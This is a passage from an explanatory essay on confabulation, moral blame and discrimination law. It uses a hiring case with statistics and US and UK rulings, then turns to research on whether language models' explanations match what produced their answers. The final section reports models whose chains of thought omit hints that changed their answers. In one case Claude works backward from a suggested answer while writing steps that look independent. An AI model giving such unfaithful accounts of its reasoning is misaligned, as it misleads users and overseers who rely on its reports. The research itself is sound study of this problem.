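Perhaps people ought to know their reasons even when they suspect nothing and nobody has been harmed. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that we are obliged to explain our attitudes by citing our reasons for holding them, and to know that those really are our reasons. For example, someone who believes that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua should be able to say that a reliable website says so. Someone who prefers a branded yogurt to the supermarket's own is open to criticism if they can say only that the advertising made it look sophisticated, even if that is true. The obligation does not apply to attitudes such as cravings, which do not normally depend on reasons.

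On Keeling's account, people confabulate because they want to have met this obligation. The stocking shoppers had no reason to prefer one of four identical pairs. Because they wanted a reason, they unknowingly gave too much weight to the fact that sheerness is a good reason for liking stockings, and too little to the fact that the pairs looked the same. Keeling suggests that this is a form of self-deception, in which a desire makes some evidence more vivid and easier to recall.

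In one set of studies, participants still gave reasons after researchers told them that nobody would ever read what they wrote, which counts against the common rival explanation that people are embarrassed to say "I don't know". Keeling also thinks people invent reasons more readily for themselves than for others, but admits that no one has tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from Emily Pronin and colleagues, who gave pairs of people a "social intelligence test" and told one person in each pair that they had scored above average and the other that they had scored below. Those told they had scored above average thought better of the test. Even after the researchers described this self-protective tendency, participants were more likely to see it in their partner's opinion of the test than in their own.

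Keeling infers that we probably have the obligation, because otherwise people would be systematically wrong in thinking they have it. It is odd to assume people are right about this when the same experiments show them making systematic mistakes about themselves. The yogurt example is more persuasive, because a preference that someone can explain only by the advertising does seem defective.

If the obligation exists, it has limited implications for blame. Keeling says that it is rational, not moral, so a shopper who breaches it can be criticized as we would criticize someone with an unfounded belief, but nobody has grounds to resent her. The obligation acquires moral weight when one person has hurt another and owes them an explanation. Both "I don't know" and a confabulation fail to meet it, but only the confabulation misleads the injured person. "I don't know" is therefore the better answer,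 and a friend who insists on hearing a reason may be making it harder to give.

Keeling's account also fits the cruel speaker less well than the shoppers. The speaker had a motive, and "I wanted to see you wince" would have been a knowledgeable explanation. To explain why the speaker gave a nobler answer, we have to add a desire to think well of oneself. That desire is common and forgivable, but most people know about it, so it is fairer to expect them to allow for it.

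### Living up to a false account

Like Doris, Jefferson thinks a false explanation can improve what people do next. She discusses a case from the philosopher Summers in which someone gives money to a beggar out of fear, then sincerely explains that it is good to help people in need. When this person passes another beggar, they will feel some pressure to give again or to find a relevant difference between the two. In one study, children became tidier when adults called them tidy than when adults stressed that tidiness was important. Jefferson notes that people have far more leeway when they label themselves, since they can also decide what counts as living up to the label.

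The same pressure can make people worse. Once Jefferson's passerby has decided that beggars only spend money on drugs, they have a reason to walk past the next one even in good weather. Standards can also slip gradually, as with a consultant she describes who overbills clients by an amount too small to trouble anyone's conscience, gets used to it, and overbills by more and more. Jefferson concludes that a justification's effect on later conduct depends on whether it appeals to a good moral principle rather than on its accuracy as an explanation. The effects should be strongest when a rationalization is also a confabulation, because the person both believes the account and feels justified by it. Someone who wrongly attributes refusing a loan to envy doesn't feel justified by that explanation, so it gives them no principle to live up to.

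Jefferson's test is whether the person would have been justified if the reason they cite had been their real reason. A speaker who resolves to be the honest one among their friends can pass this test and continue to enjoy other people's pain, as long as the remarks would be acceptable from an honest person. So the accuracy of the explanation sometimes matters for later conduct too, at least where the motive made the act wrong.

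A harmful rationalization is easier to criticize than a hidden motive. If someone walks past a beggar and explains that beggars spend everything on drugs, others can challenge that claim without knowing the real motive. The person now knowingly holds that view and can be wrong to act on it again. Others have little reason to complain about a false explanation that happens to make someone kinder, although anyone it misled might still have wanted the truth.

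### The capacity to criticize one's motives

Elden has proposed that blameworthiness depends partly on whether a person has a reasonable capacity to identify and criticize their own motives. This would at least partly excuse people who lack the capacity to identify their motives, such as a voter swayed by ballot order or a speaker who could not have recognized their cruelty with ordinary effort. The same would apply to people who can identify a motive but cannot see what is wrong with it. Someone who grew up in a family where mockery was the normal way to show affection might readily admit to enjoying a friend's discomfort and be puzzled that anyone minds.

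The proposal would not excuse people who have the capacity and fail to use it. As with McKenna's view, it therefore matters whether a general ability is enough to count as having the capacity. If it is, few adults have an excuse, since most can sometimes recognize envy or spite in themselves. If it isn't, many more have an excuse, and it is very hard for anyone else to tell who they are.

If the requirement applies to blame for the original act, Hieronymi's example of a chauvinist who could not have corrected his attitude is a strong objection to it. The friend minds the remark's cruelty, and the remark is just as cruel when the speaker is unable to see that it is.

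The objection is weaker when the requirement applies to blame for the explanation. The fault in a sincere but careless explanation is a failure to examine oneself, and someone who was unable to do so has not failed in the same way as someone who did not bother. A person could therefore deserve blame for a cruel remark but not for misexplaining it the next day.

### An apology for the wrong thing

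Ruth announces at a family lunch that her brother Daniel has lost his job, which he had asked her to keep to herself. She apologizes that evening and says she was so worried about him that it slipped out. She believes this, but their mother had been praising Daniel all through lunch, and Ruth wanted the praise to stop.

In her apology, Ruth asks Daniel to forgive her for caring too much. If he accepts, he forgives something that did not happen, and if he stays angry, he seems ungrateful for her concern. The apology also misdirects Ruth's good intentions. She resolves to call him whenever she is worried, but the next time their mother praises him, she tells everyone that he is getting divorced.

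Benson distinguishes reasons for blaming someone less from reasons for forgiving them. Someone may deserve less blame if what we expected of them was very difficult, whereas their apology and repentance give us a reason to give up blame they do deserve. Ruth's motive may have been hard for her to see, so Daniel can blame her less for getting it wrong. But her resentment of him is what he would need to forgive, and she has not repented of it.

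An apology can also fail by giving a motive worse than the real one. If the person who refused the loan was worried about money but apologizes for envy, the friend comes to believe that someone they trusted resents their success, which hurts much more than the truth would have.

After the second lunch, Daniel tells Ruth what he has noticed. Both announcements came just after their mother had praised him, and Ruth has never let slip any of their sister's secrets, although she worries about their sister more than about him. Until he told her this, Ruth had little reason to doubt her own explanation. Now she has evidence she can consciously weigh, so we need not search her past for a fault. If she refuses to think about that evidence, her ignorance begins to fit Moody-Adams's definition.

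Daniel's sister does not have to agree that she is jealous. Two lunches could be a coincidence, and Daniel may have his own reasons for thinking so. It would be enough for her to say that she can't rule jealousy out, and to stop sharing his news. But if she answers that she knows her own mind and that he has always been oversensitive, he can blame her for that answer without knowing her motive at either lunch.

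## A hiring decision judged by each view

Daniel has known his sister all his life and could compare one lunch with another, but a job applicant usually has to judge a stranger's conduct from a rejection letter alone.

Graham, a manager at an engineering firm, turns Nadia down for a job interview and tells her she lacks experience. He believes this, but he has already shortlisted a man with the same amount of experience, so something else made the difference. Perhaps Graham is prejudiced against women engineers and would have shortlisted Nadia if her file had carried a man's name. Perhaps her file was near the bottom of the pile, and he would have shortlisted her if he had read it first. Or perhaps the team she would have joined drove out the last two women who worked there, and an unrecognized wish to spare her the same treatment led him to judge her experience insufficient.

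Graham writes the same sincere letter in every version, and Nadia loses an interview she should have had. The table gives each view's verdict on him, assuming he did not know the real cause and nobody had warned him about it. "Responsible" and "answerable" mean that he is open to blame or criticism, but do not specify how much he deserves.

| View | Prejudice | Order of the files | Wish to protect her |
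|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Excused for the bias | Excused for the unfairness | Excused, but gets no credit for kindness |
| Reasons-responsiveness | Responsible if he could have seen that the files were equal | Responsible for rejecting her, less clearly for ranking her below a close rival | Responsible |
| Quality of will | Blameworthy | Not blameworthy | Slightly blameworthy at most |
| Values | Responsible only if the bias reflects something he would defend | Not responsible | Responsible if he would defend the wish |
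| Answerability | Answerable, and open to serious criticism | Answerable, but with little to criticize | Answerable for deciding on her behalf |

### Why the views disagree about prejudice

The awareness and quality-of-will views differ on whether a bias can belong to Graham's outlook if he has never consciously examined it. Levy thinks it cannot, because Graham had no chance to compare it with the rest of what he cares about. Arpaly thinks that what people fail to notice can show how little they care. If Graham skims women's files because he doesn't expect to find anything in them, he is treating the applicants with indifference, whatever he believes about himself.

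Arpaly's verdict seems right for a manager like that. It is less convincing if his prejudice is only a mistaken belief, for instance that women's job titles in this industry tend to overstate the work they did. He might believe that and still care about judging every applicant fairly.

Hatcher's weaker awareness requirement could also allow blame. If Graham could readily recall that he had just shortlisted a man with the same experience, he was conscious of a reason against rejecting Nadia and rejected her anyway. If he had forgotten the man's file, Hatcher would probably excuse him.

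On reasons-responsiveness views, Graham's responsibility depends on what he was able to see. Suppose a colleague had put the two files side by side. If Graham would have recognized that they were equal and changed his mind, he could have responded to the actual reason against rejecting Nadia. If he would have kept finding differences that weren't there, Todd and Tognazzini's requirement counts in his favor. Hieronymi would hold him answerable either way, since on her view Nadia can resent disregard that he was unable to correct.

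Doris's theory has the same difficulty with Graham's prejudice as with the dinner-party speaker's cruelty, because very few managers would defend a prejudice against women. Doris could again reply that Graham weighed an ordinary value badly. Perhaps he values a relaxed atmosphere at work and finds it easier to imagine with another man. He would then be responsible for caring too much about his own comfort. That is part of Nadia's complaint, but it leaves out the prejudice.

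### File order and misplaced kindness

The order of the files does not reflect what Graham wants or values, so quality-of-will and values views give Nadia no grounds to resent him. On an answerability view, she can still ask him to justify the rejection, because he settled the question of whether to interview her. These verdicts are compatible, since Graham can owe Nadia an explanation even if he showed her no disregard.

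On Levy's view, Graham is in much the same position as the tired parole judge. Graham knew that he was rejecting Nadia, but he didn't know that her place in the pile had made the rejection unfair.

If Graham wanted to protect Nadia, the views also disagree about whether he deserves credit for that. Shepherd and Levy deny Huck credit for a good motive he could not assess, and they would presumably say the same about Graham. Arpaly would count real concern for Nadia as good will, but that doesn't make the rejection praiseworthy. Huck did the right thing, whereas Graham took a choice away from Nadia, who may have worked on worse teams before and wanted the job anyway, and left the team free to mistreat the next woman.

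His false explanation adds to the harm, because Nadia might spend a year gaining experience she did not need. If he had told her about the team, she could have decided for herself, or asked what the firm was doing about it.

On answerability views, Graham has to defend his judgment that she was better off without the choice. That judgment may show little respect for her even if he wishes her well, and a habit of protecting women who have not asked for protection can be a form of prejudice. Quality-of-will views can imply a similar verdict if good will includes respect for other people's decisions.

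Doris's theory has the awkward consequence that Graham may be easier to hold responsible for acting on a kind motive than on a prejudice. He would probably be happy to say that he cares about applicants' welfare, so under the theory he is responsible when he acts on that concern. If he acts on a prejudice that would embarrass him, he may be excused.

### Finding the cause without asking Graham

The man with equal experience is evidence that experience did not make the difference, but he doesn't show what did. Finding that out requires checking how Graham's decisions change when the name, the order or the team changes.

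Suppose he sees 50 files under men's names and 50 matched files under women's names, shuffled together, and shortlists 30 of the men and 20 of the women. At most 20 of the 30 successful men's files have a match that also succeeded, so at least 10 women's files failed where the matching man's file got through. If the match is perfect and we ignore chance, at least 10 of his 30 rejections of women were due to the name. As with the ballots, the real number could be higher, and the totals alone are compatible with the name explaining all 30.

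In practice, chance matters, because Graham might judge two equal files differently for no lasting reason. The standard error of the difference between the two shortlisting rates is about 10 percentage points:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.098

The observed gap of 20 points is about two standard errors. If names made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear roughly one time in twenty. A 95% interval for the true gap runs from about 1 to 39 points. This suggests that names affect his decisions, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

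That calculation treats the two sets of files as separate samples. Taking the pairing into account can make the evidence much stronger or weaker, because different patterns of choices can produce the same totals of 30 men and 20 women. If Graham treated both files alike in 40 pairs and chose only the man in the other 10, chance would produce a split that one-sided about once in 500 tries. If he chose only the man in 30 pairs and only the woman in the other 20, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

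Even the clearer pattern would not show why Graham rejected Nadia. If his real decisions resemble the test, at least a third of the women he rejects would have done better under a man's name, but Nadia may not be one of them. The pattern is a good reason for the firm to have someone else read her application, but a poor reason to tell the whole office that Graham rejected her out of sexism.

If every file is for a job on the hostile team, the names test also can't distinguish prejudice from protectiveness, because a protective manager would reject more women too. The researcher could repeat the test with jobs on a friendlier team. Protectiveness becomes more likely if the gap between men and women disappears, and prejudice if it persists. To test whether order matters, the researcher could move the same files up and down the pile and see whether men near the bottom also do badly.

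Ordinary records can help when nobody can run an experiment. If Graham passed Nadia's file to a colleague with a vacancy elsewhere, that fits a wish to protect her much better than it fits contempt for women engineers. Weightmans, a British law firm, advises employers to keep a clear record of their reasons for recruitment decisions, but Graham's record would only preserve his mistaken account of his reasons. It would be more useful to record how much experience each applicant had, when he read each file and whom he shortlisted.

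### How US courts test a stated reason

American courts commonly test an employer's explanation with a procedure from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer, laid off Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, in a round of layoffs in 1964. He protested that the company's hiring was racist and joined a "stall-in" in which drivers blocked the main roads to the plant at the morning shift change. When he applied for an advertised mechanic's job in 1965, the company turned him down, citing his part in the protests.

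Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject people because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Under the Court's procedure, Green first had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he had applied for a job he was qualified for, and that the company had rejected him and kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The company then had to state a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason, after which Green was entitled to a fair chance to show that the reason was a pretext. In a 1981 case, *Burdine*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained this last step as proving that the stated reasons were not the employer's true reasons. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not.

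Much of the evidence the Court suggested in *McDonnell Douglas* does not depend on what employers say about their own motives. Evidence that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something as serious as the stall-in would be especially relevant. Courts could also consider how the company had treated Green while he worked there, how it had reacted to his lawful activism, and statistics about its treatment of minority employees. But the Court cautioned that such general findings may not settle an individual hiring decision, particularly when the employer has an otherwise justifiable reason. The 50 matched pairs have the same limitation. The Court sent the case back for a new trial without deciding whether the company's reason was a pretext.

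The man Graham shortlisted would help Nadia's case as a rehired white protester would have helped Green's. But the Court also called a pretext a "coverup", which describes a liar better than Graham. Elsewhere it asked whether the decision "was in reality racially premised", whatever the stated reasons, and that wording could cover a sincere mistake. The uncertainty matters because these cases depend on whether the employer intentionally discriminated. Nadia could prove that Graham's explanation was false and still face an argument that he did not intend to discriminate.

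The procedure remains in force, although some judges want to abandon it. In 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Ames v. Ohio*, about a heterosexual woman who lost a promotion to a lesbian and was then demoted and replaced by a gay man. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the lower courts had ruled against her because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting reverse discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected this extra requirement. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SCOTUS rejects heightened burden for reverse discrimination claims* reports that Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch wanted to discard the whole procedure, at least at summary judgment, when a judge can end a case before trial if the facts are not in dispute. They argued that it makes workers prove their case when they should only have to show a genuine dispute.

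The Court has since turned down several chances to reconsider the procedure. In January 2026, it declined without comment to hear *Licinio v. New York*. Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking summary judgment in employment discrimination litigation* (2026) reported that federal courts still disagreed about whether the procedure is necessary. In October 2026, the Court declined again, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that if the Court abandoned the procedure, employers would win far fewer cases at summary judgment, so more would settle or go to trial.

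One of the recent challenges involves explanations that are true but incomplete. Mays and Biggerman (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Court to overrule *McDonnell Douglas* on behalf of William Shelton, who had sued a housing authority in Ohio. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential castaway part 2 the McDonnell Douglas doctrine*, the petition's fallback question was whether workers must disprove the employer's stated reason even though Title VII recognizes that a decision can have more than one motivating factor. Suppose Graham had real doubts about Nadia's experience but would not have rejected a man over them. Nadia could not show that the doubts played no part, so if the law required her to, she would lose even though her sex had made the difference.

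### Subconscious motives in British law

British courts have dealt with unrecognized motives more directly. London Regional Transport turned Nagarajan down for another job after he had brought several race discrimination claims against it and associated companies. An industrial tribunal found that his interviewers had been "consciously or subconsciously" influenced by their knowledge of those claims. The Court of Appeal ruled against him, holding that victimization (treating someone worse for having complained of discrimination) required a conscious motive.

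In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed that decision. According to XpertHR's *Race discrimination*, the court held it was enough that his earlier complaints had significantly influenced the outcome, even if the interviewers did not realize it.

One of the judges, Lord Nicholls, applied the same reasoning to direct race discrimination. *Bias may not be intentional*, a summary of the case, quotes his remark that "we do not always recognise our own prejudices". Even if an employer sincerely believes that race had nothing to do with a rejection, a tribunal can infer from the surrounding circumstances that race was the reason. The tribunal must find out why the employer treated the applicant less favorably, but it does not have to find that the employer knew the reason.

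The Equality Act 2010 replaced the legislation that applied to Nagarajan. It forbids treating someone less favorably "because of" a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Tribunals still rely on the 1999 ruling. For example, the Employment Tribunal's *Miss A Epelle v Clyde Co LLP Others* cites Lord Nicholls when it sets out the law on direct discrimination.

Under section 136 of the Act, if the facts could support a finding of discrimination without another explanation, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. This helps applicants more than the American procedure, under which the employer only has to state a reason before the burden of proof returns to the applicant. Graham's sincerity would not be enough to meet the employer's burden under the Act, since he could be sincere and still have rejected Nadia because of her sex.

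An applicant still needs facts that point toward discrimination. In a recent appeal, an employer had been slow to tell a worker why it had not promoted him. The tribunal had found that race did not explain the decision, and Judge James Tayler held that its findings could not support an inference that race explained the delay. An unexplained delay is suspicious only if something connects it to race. In Nadia's case, a man with the same experience got an interview, which points toward discrimination.

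### What liability can and cannot show about blame

British law can hold an employer liable even when the person who made the decision meant well. In 2009, the UK Supreme Court found that a Jewish school in London had discriminated by race when it refused a place to a boy whose mother's conversion did not meet its Orthodox test. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Jewish Free School policy on admissions in breach of race relations law* (2010), English law allows no defense of justification for direct race discrimination, so the discriminator's motive is practically irrelevant. Lord Hope, who dissented, agreed that a good motive cannot excuse racial discrimination. But he thought motive could help show whether race was the ground for the decision, and he believed the school had acted on religious grounds.

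Direct sex discrimination works in much the same way. If Graham rejects Nadia because the team mistreats women, he treats her less favorably because she is a woman, and his kindness is no defense. If the team bullied every newcomer and he would have rejected a man to spare him too, her sex would not be the reason. His kindness might be the same in both cases, so Nadia can learn little about his attitude toward her from whether he is liable.

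An honest mistake does not always protect an employer either. In a 2026 case that DAC Beachcroft describes, the Home Office investigated a job applicant named Shah for using a scheme that gave disabled applicants a better chance of an interview. It later accepted his explanation. A tribunal dismissed his claim of discrimination arising from disability because the Home Office had genuinely but wrongly believed that he was dishonest. An appeal tribunal ruled this approach wrong and sent the case back. Quality-of-will views, by contrast, have to consider whether a mistake was honest before blaming the person who made it.

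Nadia would probably have no discrimination claim if the order of the files decided the matter, even though she lost the interview for a worse reason than lack of experience. Neither Title VII nor the Equality Act forbids arbitrary decisions as such. Order could matter legally if it disadvantaged one group, for example if the firm's software placed people who had taken career breaks at the bottom and most of them were women. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court restricted neutral-looking employment practices that exclude Black workers and cannot be shown to relate to the job. If a manager knew that order affected his judgment and didn't bother to shuffle the files, applicants could fairly blame him for carelessness even if they had no legal claim.

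A legal finding can be good evidence about what caused a decision, because a tribunal may have seen files and heard witnesses that an applicant could never have examined alone. But in a civil case it may establish only that prejudice was more likely than not. That can be enough to make the firm compensate Nadia and still leave too much doubt to justify denouncing Graham. If she loses, the evidence may have been too weak to prove prejudice, so the result does not clear him.

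Even a correct finding that Nadia's sex was the reason for Graham's decision would not show how much blame he deserves. He could have acted out of contempt for women, a mistaken belief about their careers or a misguided wish to protect them. A British tribunal also does not have to decide whether he knew his explanation was false, which Nadia would want to know before deciding whether he had lied to her.

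## Whether AI explanations match what produced the behavior

Graham's employer could test him by changing only the name on a file. Researchers can test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, in a similar way. A model can answthe same question in two separate conversations with no memory of the other, so researchers can see whether changing one detail changes a particular answer. The stocking study, by contrast, could show only that position affected a group of choices.

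If a model had screened Nadia's application, it could have written her a rejection letter as fluent as Graham's. The letter would be faithful to the degree that it reported the factors, good or bad, that produced the rejection. If her sex had been the deciding factor, a letter that gave it as the reason would be faithful, but the decision would still be discriminatory.

### How a model produces answers and explanations

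A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and uses the result to pick a likely next word or piece of a word. It adds that to the text and starts again. Developers train the model instead of writing the rules for these calculations themselves. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well, and further training rewards replies that people or automated graders prefer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

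Many models write a chain of thought before they answer. This can help, because each new word depends on everything written so far. A model finding the perimeter of a right triangle can write that the longest side is 13 centimeters, then use that number in the next line. But the calculations behind each word can also use information that never appears in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe how a model can write 16 for the longest side, then add 13 in a later step without mentioning the correction. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written reasoning.

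When a language model explains an answer it has already given, it generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer. It can draw on the conversation and on some internal values kept from processing it, but it has no log of its calculations to copy. It learned to explain largely from people's explanations, and what it writes can closely resemble those while being wrong about the calculation. A chain of thought has a better chance of being faithful because it comes before the answer and can help cause it, but neither kind of text is guaranteed to be accurate.

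### The hint test

Researchers often measure faithfulness by planting a cue and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again in a new conversation with a cue added, such as a note that a professor favors answer C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the one the cue suggested.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

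The result is a ratio:

Faithfulness rate = changed answers whose explanation mentions the cue ÷ all answers the cue changed

Suppose a researcher adds a cue to 200 questions. The cue changes 50 of the model's answers, and 20 of the explanations for those 50 answers mention it. The faithfulness rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The rate excludes the other 150 questions because the cue didn't visibly influence their answers, so it doesn't measure how easily cues sway a model. A model that follows nearly every cue can score 100% if its explanations always mention them.

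Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Barez and colleagues describe one version, in which the correct option in a prompt was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked whatever was in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the bias pointed to wrong answers. The models' explanations never mentioned position, just as the stocking shoppers' explanations had not.

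*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results of a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which tried six kinds of hints on two newer models that write long chains of thought. When a hint changed its answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to run. Young asked each model 498 questions with hints, and each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and overall 69.7% of the chains of thought acknowledged them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

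DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young thinks the increase probably came from more explicit hints, a broader test for acknowledgment, and possible changes to the model. A model's faithfulness rate is therefore not fixed, and these figures can't be carried over to newer models.

Even on the same chains of thought, the acknowledgment rate depends on what counts as acknowledging the hint. Young's main method used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted a chain of thought as acknowledging the hint if it contained a telltale phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

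| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase matching, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden labels in the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

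The gap for the professor hint suggests that many chains of thought mention the professor's opinion without making clear that it decided the answer. Graham could similarly write in his notes that Nadia is a woman without revealing that this counted against her. Someone trying to find out why she lost the interview would need to know that being a woman counted against her.

Barez and colleagues, citing Zaman and Srivastava, note that the hint test can also make models look less faithful than they are. A hint might work indirectly, perhaps by leading the model to examine an option it would otherwise have overlooked. The chain of thought would then correctly report what seemed to favor that option. Such an explanation is incomplete but not made up, like a shopper's remark that the last pair of stockings felt smoother.

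However, a model can mention the planted hint and leave out other influences that nobody tested for. Planted hints are also unusually easy to put into words. Young's test included a version that moved the suggested answer to the top of the list without adding text, but this changed only 186 answers, and Young left that version out of the comparison.

### What the reader sees

Users often see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the chain of thought. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which used the same questions and models, found a mismatch of this kind in 55.4% of 10,506 cases.

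Young concludes that models recognize the influence and "systematically suppress" it in their answers. That goes beyond the evidence, because the prompt asked the model only to select an answer, not to say what influenced it. A student who circles option C on an exam without explaining why is not suppressing the reason. The omission would be more troubling if a user asked directly what led to the answer and the model still left out the hint.

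Even a detailed chain of thought can have little to do with the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step affected a model's answer. Adding a cue that suggested an answer raised one small model's agreement with that answer from 37% to 95%, and in most cases none of the steps it then wrote had any real effect on its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning stayed highly similar and only the final attribution changed, except with GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed along with its answer. If almost the same reasoning can precede either answer, it doesn't explain why the model gave one rather than the other.

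### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The hint test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic also traced some of the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It found separate paths running at the same time. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 always add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

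But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that this mismatch comes from training. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but it had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide, and developed its own method.

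The schoolbook method is a good justification for the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but it is false as a report of what produced the answer. It is also the kind of guess an onlooker would make, much like the human explanations that Nisbett and Wilson studied.

The researchers tested their account by changing an internal feature in a related task, where Claude had to supply the year of a publication. When they replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the last digit of the year changed from 5 to 8, as it should if Claude was using that feature to add. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the calculation, even on short prompts. The method therefore gives good evidence that Claude used the paths the researchers found, but weaker evidence that it used no others.

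Another of Anthropic's examples comes closer to a bad motive. When researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they could find no trace of one. When they also suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backward. If the suggested result was 4 and the last step was to multiply by 5, it settled on 0.8 for the cosine, because 0.8 times 5 is 4. The written steps ran forward and appeared to confirm the suggestion independently. A user checking their own work to see whether Claude reached the same answer on its own would be misled. By contrast, when Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched what the researchers saw inside the model.

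### Whether models can detect their own internal states

Despite these failures, a model's reports about itself may sometimes be connected to what is happening inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for a connection by directly changing a model's internal activity. For example, Lindsey isolated the concept of text in capital letters by recording a Claude model's internal activity as it read such text and subtracting its activity on a comparable prompt. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity in a different conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

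At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. They reported the concept before it had affected their output, so they could not have inferred it from their own words. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually failed, and that they may have made up other details, such as calling the thought "overly intense".

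Lindsey also tested whether Claude could recognize words it had not chosen. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation. When asked about it, Claude normally described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activity before the word appeared, Claude described it as intentional. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the transcript. The experiment also shows how someone could lead a model to claim an output it did not produce, much as the experimenters who switched the photographs led people to defend choices they had not made.

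Others soon found similar abilities in open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that before its final stages of training, Google's Gemma 3 reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After that training, the false alarms stopped, but the model detected only 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength. When the researchers disabled the part of its internal activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore hide an ability it has. *Latent Introspection* (2026) adds that a model's middle layers contain information about the injection, which weakens before it can affect the output, so detection rates based on what models write may understate this ability.

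It is less clear what models are detecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that an injected concept makes a model's activity unusual, so a model could report an injection whenever anything seems unusual. They added trials in which a strange prompt, rather than a change to the model's internal activity, pushed the model toward a concept. Four open-weight models frequently reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used. They also argue that accuracy alone would not settle the question, because a simple alarm that goes off when some internal value gets too high could be very accurate without the system monitoring itself in any richer sense.

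*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) later identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where in the text it says the intervention occurred. In November 2026, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) described an injected state that models almost never report. The injected pattern, associated with pain, changed the model's behavior and remained detectable at the point where its answer took shape. The model could be trained to name the state without error. When it had no such training, it hardly ever reported the state more often than in matched control trials, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

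For questions about motives, that result matters more than the 20% figure. Noticing that something is odd is different from knowing why one gave an answer, and here a state changed what the model did but barely affected what it reported. The best evidence on the other side comes from a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe. Plunkett's team trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when sorting cases, and the models then reported those weights accurately, which is close to reporting what their decisions depend on. The models may have been drawing on stored knowledge of their own tendencies, as a person can know that they are usually impatient without noticing it at the moment. Even so, Nadia would have learned something useful from a screening model that could accurately report how much weight it gives to career breaks. According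 to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), training can strengthen this ability.

### How training and prompts change the reasons

Developers can also change which reasons a model gives. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models, giving them a small amount of extra training. They trained one version of each model on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, drawn partly from Reddit, and another on inverted rules that favored self-interest. For each of 100 dilemmas, the models then had to choose an action and explain it. In some, a personal assistant discovers a secret that a user is keeping from a partner. In others, a human resources system finds that favoritism decided a promotion or appointment.

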